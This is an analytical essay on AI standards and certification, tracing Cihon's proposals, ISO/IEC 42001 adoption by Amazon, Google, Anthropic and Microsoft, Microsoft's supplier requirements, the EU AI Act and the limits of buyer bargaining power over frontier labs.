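The further an activity is from an ordinary sale, the harder it is to give anyone a reason to adopt a standard for it, which Cihon regards as a basic limit of the approach. A bank that buys a customer-service chatbot can ask the vendor for a certificate. But it has no obvious way to ask how the lab ran an experiment two years earlier, and it may not care, since an accident in that experiment would have hurt someone else. If a lab builds a model only for its own research, there is no buyer to ask for a certificate.

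Markets alone won't produce safety rules for basic research. Cihon thought such rules would need a concerted effort by the AI community, and he knew of no precedent for a basic research standard.

Cihon sketched two standards that such an effort might produce, one of which is a safety process for research. The simplest version would have researchers fill in a checklist before they start, recording exactly what the system should do, what makes it robust and how they will check that it behaves as intended. A fuller version would sort projects by risk, set precautions for each level and have outside certifiers confirm that labs take them. Certifiers might even monitor researchers' use of large amounts of computing hardware in real time, which is far more intrusive than an ISO 14001 auditor's yearly visit.

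The other prototype would measure AI systems' capabilities the same way everywhere. It could help decide how dangerous a project is, or give governments a common measure for a treaty, much as ISO's greenhouse-gas standards support the Paris climate agreement. In 2019 the tests it could build on were narrow, such as ImageNet, for recognising images, and GLUE, which combines nine language tasks. Cihon warned that a measurement standard could not come ahead of the science. This limit also holds back the safety process, because risk levels are hard to defend without an agreed way of measuring capabilities.

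### From spreading standards to checking them

In *AI Certification* (2021), Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues moved from studying how standards spread to studying whether certificates work. They treat a certificate mainly as a signal to outsiders, who know little about how an AI system works. Bias may show up only after many uses, and outsiders can't see at all whether a lab tested the system properly.

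They describe two ways certification can fail. In symbol-substance decoupling, a company implements the standard only symbolically. In means-ends decoupling, a plant follows every procedure but the river is no cleaner, because the procedures were the wrong ones. An AI scheme could fail in the second way if it required developers to use a particular demographically diverse dataset, which would hold them back once a better one existed.

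Cihon and colleagues cite studies that link ISO 14001 certification to environmental practices, and those practices to better performance. They take this as evidence that well-designed certification schemes change conduct, but that conclusion is too optimistic given the mixed record.

Their survey of seven AI certification programmes and proposals found none that certified management processes, as ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 do. (ISO and IEC published a standard for this, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023.) Malta's government had launched a voluntary scheme for AI systems in 2020, relying on demand from public buyers, businesses and consumers, but had received no applications.

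For more advanced AI, they suggest certifying research itself and emphasising things that go out of date slowly, such as ethics training for developers. They also think certification may stop helping once a system matches or exceeds people in many domains, because people may be unable to make the corrections that a failed audit calls for. The checking would then have to happen during development.

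### Is ISO the right place for frontier AI?

By 2024 several governments had set up AI safety institutes, state bodies with the expertise to study and test advanced models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries that could use these institutes to help develop standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The United States and its allies could move quickly, but other countries might reject their rules. An agreement between the United States and China would suit standards that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. SC 42 has the broadest membership and the most legitimacy, but most of its members lack deep AI expertise, it normally revises standards only every five years, and most of its standards are behind a paywall. The allies could write standards first and submit them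 to SC 42 later, which is close to Cihon's advice to develop standards elsewhere and then hand them over.

Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, using fairness in large language models as their case. The interviewees thought that few firms adopted international AI standards. Guidance from industry groups and safety institutes competes with these standards, a certificate may lose its value when the model changes, and ISO takes 18 to 36 months to write a standard. OpenAI was still largely absent from the process. Roberts and Ziosi add that supplier requirements work best where a few large buyers dominate a market, as the carmakers did. Companies in every sector buy general-purpose AI, so buying power is divided among many customers.

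They conclude that ISO should handle "trailing-edge" problems, which are well understood and suit management standards, and leave new testing methods to quicker organisations. That keeps Cihon's approach for the settled parts of AI but largely abandons it for the frontier. Their evidence is expert opinion on one topic, fairness, which may be unusually hard to standardise because countries disagree about what is fair. But their objection that ISO is too slow applies to almost any frontier topic.

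AI labs have written their own frontier safety frameworks, which are something like Cihon's safety process and set capability thresholds that trigger extra precautions. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five of these, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, with international standards for managing risk. The frameworks are concrete, but they often don't explain why a threshold was chosen, or how likely and severe the harm beyond it would be. The international standards require this reasoning, but they are abstract, and their drafters did not have frontier AI in mind. The memo recommends combining the two.

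Other proposals concentrate on enforcement. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) extends the insurance approach with standards that translate technical risks into financial ones that insurers, investors and buyers can price. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls on governments and large buyers to say they will favour certified systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, that would write safeguard standards and might eventually send auditors into data centres. Inspectors, and in principle insurers that cover a lab's accidents, could oversee research that is never sold, which buyers could not influence by favouring certified products.

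### Frontier standards in 2026

Both of Cihon's prototypes now have partial counterparts in formal standards work. Cihon urged researchers to join the AI committee of INCITS, an American standards body. According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), INCITS is writing a framework for risks unique to frontier AI, including new biological and cybersecurity threats. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has endorsed the framework.

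Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI with benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark*. It would standardise testing methods but would not provide a common measure of how dangerous a system is. The standard's editor, James Gealy, also leads preliminary work on a standard for AI model safety, according to FS Club's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*.

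OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a standards body of their own, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They are modeling it on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the labs had first wanted federal oversight. They now plan to go ahead without it and hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, also calls for international standards, with common measurements and incident reporting.

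Cihon argued in 2019 that international standards bodies offered labs more reach and legitimacy than closed self-regulation. FINRA's power comes from US law, which requires most brokers to join, and a government agency supervises it. A body that three labs run without government oversight would have no such power over a fourth lab that stayed out.

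## How far has ISO/IEC 42001 followed the same route?

ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in December 2023, and its best-known adopters so far are large sellers of AI services. Microsoft, one of them, added the standard to its supplier terms within a year, much as Ford had done with ISO 14001, but loosened the requirement in 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 also lacks the support that European law gave ISO 9001.

### What the standard requires

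ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and controls an organisation uses to govern the AI it develops, provides or uses. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would first decide which products the system covers and who is responsible for them. It would then carry out a risk assessment to work out what could go wrong and how badly, and an impact assessment, which focuses on the people the software affects, in this case the applicants.

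Next the company chooses controls, such as checks on training data, instructions for users, monitoring after launch and a way to report faults. It compares them with a list in an annex to the standard and writes a statement of applicability, in which it lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out the others. The company must also audit its own system regularly, and senior managers must review the results. An auditor from a certification body then checks all of this.

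None of these steps limits how often the software may be wrong or unfair. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page about its own certificate, acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". If the company finds that its software marks down older applicants, the standard requires it to assess the risk and decide what to do, but discrimination law determines how much is allowed. ISO 14001 likewise leaves the limit on zinc in the plant's waste water to the law.

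Firms that already hold another ISO management-system certificate have less work to do to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. Coalfire, which assesses companies' security and compliance, notes that the AI standard shares clause numbers and titles with ISO's other management-system standards, and that an appendix explains how to combine them. GlobalSTD lists 96,709 certificates in 2024 for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, and many of the holders are presumably technology firms. They could add the AI standard fairly cheaply, just as firms with ISO 9001 systems could add ISO 14001.

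The rules for bodies that certify firms to ISO/IEC 42001 came later than the standard itself. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general ones for certification bodies, including what their auditors need to know. In January 2026 Britain's accreditation service accredited its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). American accreditation began earlier, and Amazon, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft all announced certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. Their auditors had to follow the general rules but had less guidance on how to audit AI. Firms still choose and pay their auditors under ISO/IEC 42006, so the basic conflict of interest remains.

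### Who has certified, and for what

The companies' own announcements give dates and scopes: Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* for Amazon, Manfra (2024) for Google, Anthropic (2025), and Bell's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2025) for Microsoft.

| Company | Announced | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
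| Amazon Web Services | November 2024 | Four services: Bedrock (access to AI models), Q Business (a workplace assistant), Textract (reading documents) and Transcribe (speech to text) |
| Google Cloud | December 2024 | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, as Google now lists them |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | "Our AI management system" |
| Microsoft | March 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |

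Microsoft has another certificate for Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, the service through which it sells access to OpenAI's and other models. IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite open-source models (Gauthier and Leist, *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*).

These scopes differ widely. A certificate for a transcription service gives no information about how the same company trains its largest model. Anthropic's announcement describes the scope of its certificate broadly, but Anthropic lists the certificate in a help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work. A customer would have to read the certificate itself to know whether it covers research.

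It is less clear whether OpenAI is certified. CEPA includes it among the certified companies, but OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists certificates for information security and privacy and none for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* doesn't list one either. CEPA may have meant Microsoft's certificate, which covers OpenAI models on Azure, but that certificate concerns how Microsoft runs its service and would not show how OpenAI developed the models.

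Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) includes a self-assessment questionnaire for Grok. The same registry records ISO/IEC 42001 for Anthropic, in Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025). xAI could still hold a certificate that is recorded elsewhere, but a questionnaire gives weaker assurance than a certificate because the company answers the questions itself.

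Amazon completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. This could mean that Amazon runs its system well or that the auditor was lenient, and the announcement gives no details that would show which.

A worldwide count would be more informative than announcements, since companies rarely announce that they don't have a certificate. According to GlobalSTD's summary, the 2024 ISO Survey covers sixteen standards, including one with only 26 certificates, but it doesn't cover ISO/IEC 42001. The survey therefore has no early figure to compare with those for ISO 14001.

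### Microsoft's rule for its suppliers

Microsoft runs a worldwide programme to check suppliers that handle personal or confidential data or use AI in their work for the company. A new supplier can't start work until it has completed the checks, according to the programme's web page, *SSPA*.

Microsoft added AI requirements to the programme on 23 September 2024. According to Schellman's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements*, there were 18, including naming someone responsible for each AI system and telling Microsoft about failures. Most suppliers could either hire an independent assessor to confirm that they met these requirements or submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Suppliers whose service involved a "sensitive use" of AI had to have the certificate.

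Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2025) gives examples of sensitive uses, including credit scoring, university admissions, medical diagnosis and media generators that could produce election propaganda. The AI rules applied only to suppliers that owned or controlled an AI system, so suppliers that used Copilot or another company's AI were usually exempt.

The rule for sensitive uses was a full supplier requirement, and it lasted about eighteen months. The next edition, Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), drops that rule and lets every supplier of AI systems choose between an independent assessment and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It also extends the requirement for outside assurance to suppliers that install or run AI systems, including systems that other companies developed.

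Microsoft's penalty is stricter than Ford's, which didn't rule out further orders. Suppliers must declare every year that they comply, and those with AI systems must also supply the outside evidence. Microsoft then marks each supplier green or red, and its purchasing software blocks new orders to those marked red. The guide doesn't report how many suppliers have lost orders, so it is hard to know how strictly Microsoft applies the rule.

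Which of the two kinds of evidence suppliers choose will affect how far the certificate spreads. The independent assessment covers only a supplier's work for Microsoft, whereas other customers may also recognise an ISO certificate. A supplier that depends on Microsoft has little reason to pay for wider recognition, but one that sells to fifty large companies may prefer a single certificate to fifty assessments. Clougherty and Grajek described the same saving for ISO 9000. It grows only if other buyers also ask for the standard.

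Evidence about other buyers is harder to interpret. Microsoft calls responsible AI "a business and regulatory imperative" on its Azure certificate page, but that page promotes a certified product. Schellman, which sells both the certificate and the alternative assessment, presents the supplier rule as a sign that Microsoft has embraced the standard. Most companies keep their contracts private, so other buyers may have similar terms. Some firms may also get certified without a buyer requiring it. An executive at Synthesia, a London AI video company, told CEPA that standards gave the company structure while regulation lagged behind AI.

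### Europe wrote its own standard

Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. ISO/IEC 42001 covers much of the same ground, so a certified company would already have done some of this work.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity, under which authorities assume that a company meets a legal duty if it follows the matching standard. Under the AI Act, that benefit comes from European standards that the European Commission has formally recognised. CEN and CENELEC, Europe's standards bodies, published a European standard for quality management in July 2026, but CEPA wrote afterwards that the Commission had yet to recognise it.

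ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management of AI in general, and the organisation has considerable freedom to set its own objectives and decide which risks to accept. The European standard translates specific legal duties into procedures for a high-risk product, so the company with the hiring software can't satisfy the law by showing that it consistently followed a policy it set for itself.

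Companies also have more time to comply than they expected. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

European law once favoured the ISO quality standard itself, but for AI it favours a different standard. CEPA expects many companies to adopt both, though it warns that small vendors may struggle with the cost. If a small vendor of high-risk systems in Europe can afford only one, it will probably choose the one that helps it comply with the law.

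### A hospital buys a chatbot

Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The vendor has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers the chatbot. The vendor rents the underlying language model through a cloud service, and both the cloud company and the model's developer have their own certificates.

The vendor's auditor checks that the vendor has considered what bad advice could do to patients, chosen controls, assigned responsibility for complaints and managed its own suppliers. The cloud company's certificate covers how it runs the service. The developer's certificate, if its scope includes the model, covers how the developer manages the model's risks in general, and the developer may never have heard of this hospital.

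None of these certificates covers the hospital. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* tells customers that they are not "automatically certified by association". Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* tells customers who want certification to have an assessor examine their own controls and how they have set up Copilot. The hospital still has to decide which questions the chatbot may answer and when a nurse should take over.

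Three certificates do not guarantee that anyone has measured how often the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. Suppose it does so once in every 1,000 answers, and the vendor tests it on 500 questions before launch. The chance of finding no dangerous answers is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. In that case, the vendor records a clean result, and the auditor sees a documented test that followed the vendor's procedure. If patients then ask 20,000 questions a month, about 20 of the answers will be dangerous.

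A test of about 3,000 questions would have a 95% chance of catching at least one such answer. The standard doesn't prescribe the number of questions, although a vendor that takes its risk assessment seriously might calculate it. The developer may also update the model between the auditor's yearly visits, and then the vendor's results may no longer apply.

### Models that no one buys

Some of the most capable models may never reach a customer. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If a model is never sold, a buyer like Ford would have no contract in which to put a supplier requirement. This is the extreme case of Cihon's point about activities far from the market.

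Keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk, as Anthropic told Axios. Employees can still use it for research, and it can still act on the company's computers.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to AI that an organisation develops or uses as well as AI that it sells, so a lab could include its internal models in the certificate's scope. A large customer could make this a condition of buying the lab's public products, but it would be using up bargaining power on a model it will never have access to. The certificate would also show only that the lab had a process for managing the risk, without guaranteeing that the model was under control.

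### Who can afford to walk away?

A buyer can credibly threaten to leave a supplier over a missing certificate only if it would lose less by switching than the certificate is worth to it. A carmaker could replace most of its suppliers, but only a few companies make the strongest AI models.

A buyer can credibly threaten to leave an uncertified supplier only if switching would cost less than the certificate is worth to the buyer. If a certificate is worth $50,000 a year, a carmaker that would lose $20,000 a year by switching foundries can make that threat. A software company that would lose $500,000 a year in quality by switching to the next-best model cannot, because the model's developer knows it will stay. Even the carmakers, with thousands of suppliers to choose from, did not get most plants certified on time.

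Bargaining power also differs along the supply chain. Microsoft is in the carmakers' position when it deals with a small software vendor. But if that vendor builds on a leading model, its own supplier is a very large developer, and the vendor has little chance of changing the developer's terms.

Buyers' weak bargaining power is less of an obstacle to certification itself, because a certificate costs little compared with a frontier developer's other expenses. Anthropic and Google obtained certificates without any public sign that a customer forced them to. Bargaining power matters more when a buyer wants a larger concession, such as a delayed release or access for outside testers.

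Some customers do have that power. A cloud company that offers models from several developers loses relatively little by dropping one developer, while that developer loses access to many customers at once. Governments buy on a large scale and can write safety conditions into their contracts. But the cloud companies have mixed motives, since Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Microsoft had its own service for OpenAI's models certified, and the public record doesn't show whether it asked OpenAI to get certified too.

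A strong buyer can also ask for more than a certificate. The hospital could require its vendor to run the 3,000-question test on every new version of the model and share the results. In 2024, Microsoft similarly required suppliers to red-team their AI systems and fix the vulnerabilities before deployment. Schellman found no control in ISO/IEC 42001 specific to red teaming, but thought the results would help with the risk assessments the standard requires.

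This left a gap in Microsoft's rule. Microsoft accepted an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as outside evidence for all its AI requirements, so a certified supplier could meet the red-teaming requirement with little more than its own declaration. Microsoft dropped that requirement in March 2026, according to Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026), along with one to disclose which demographic groups an AI system might serve badly. It kept the requirements for risk assessment and monitoring, which are much closer to what ISO/IEC 42001 covers.
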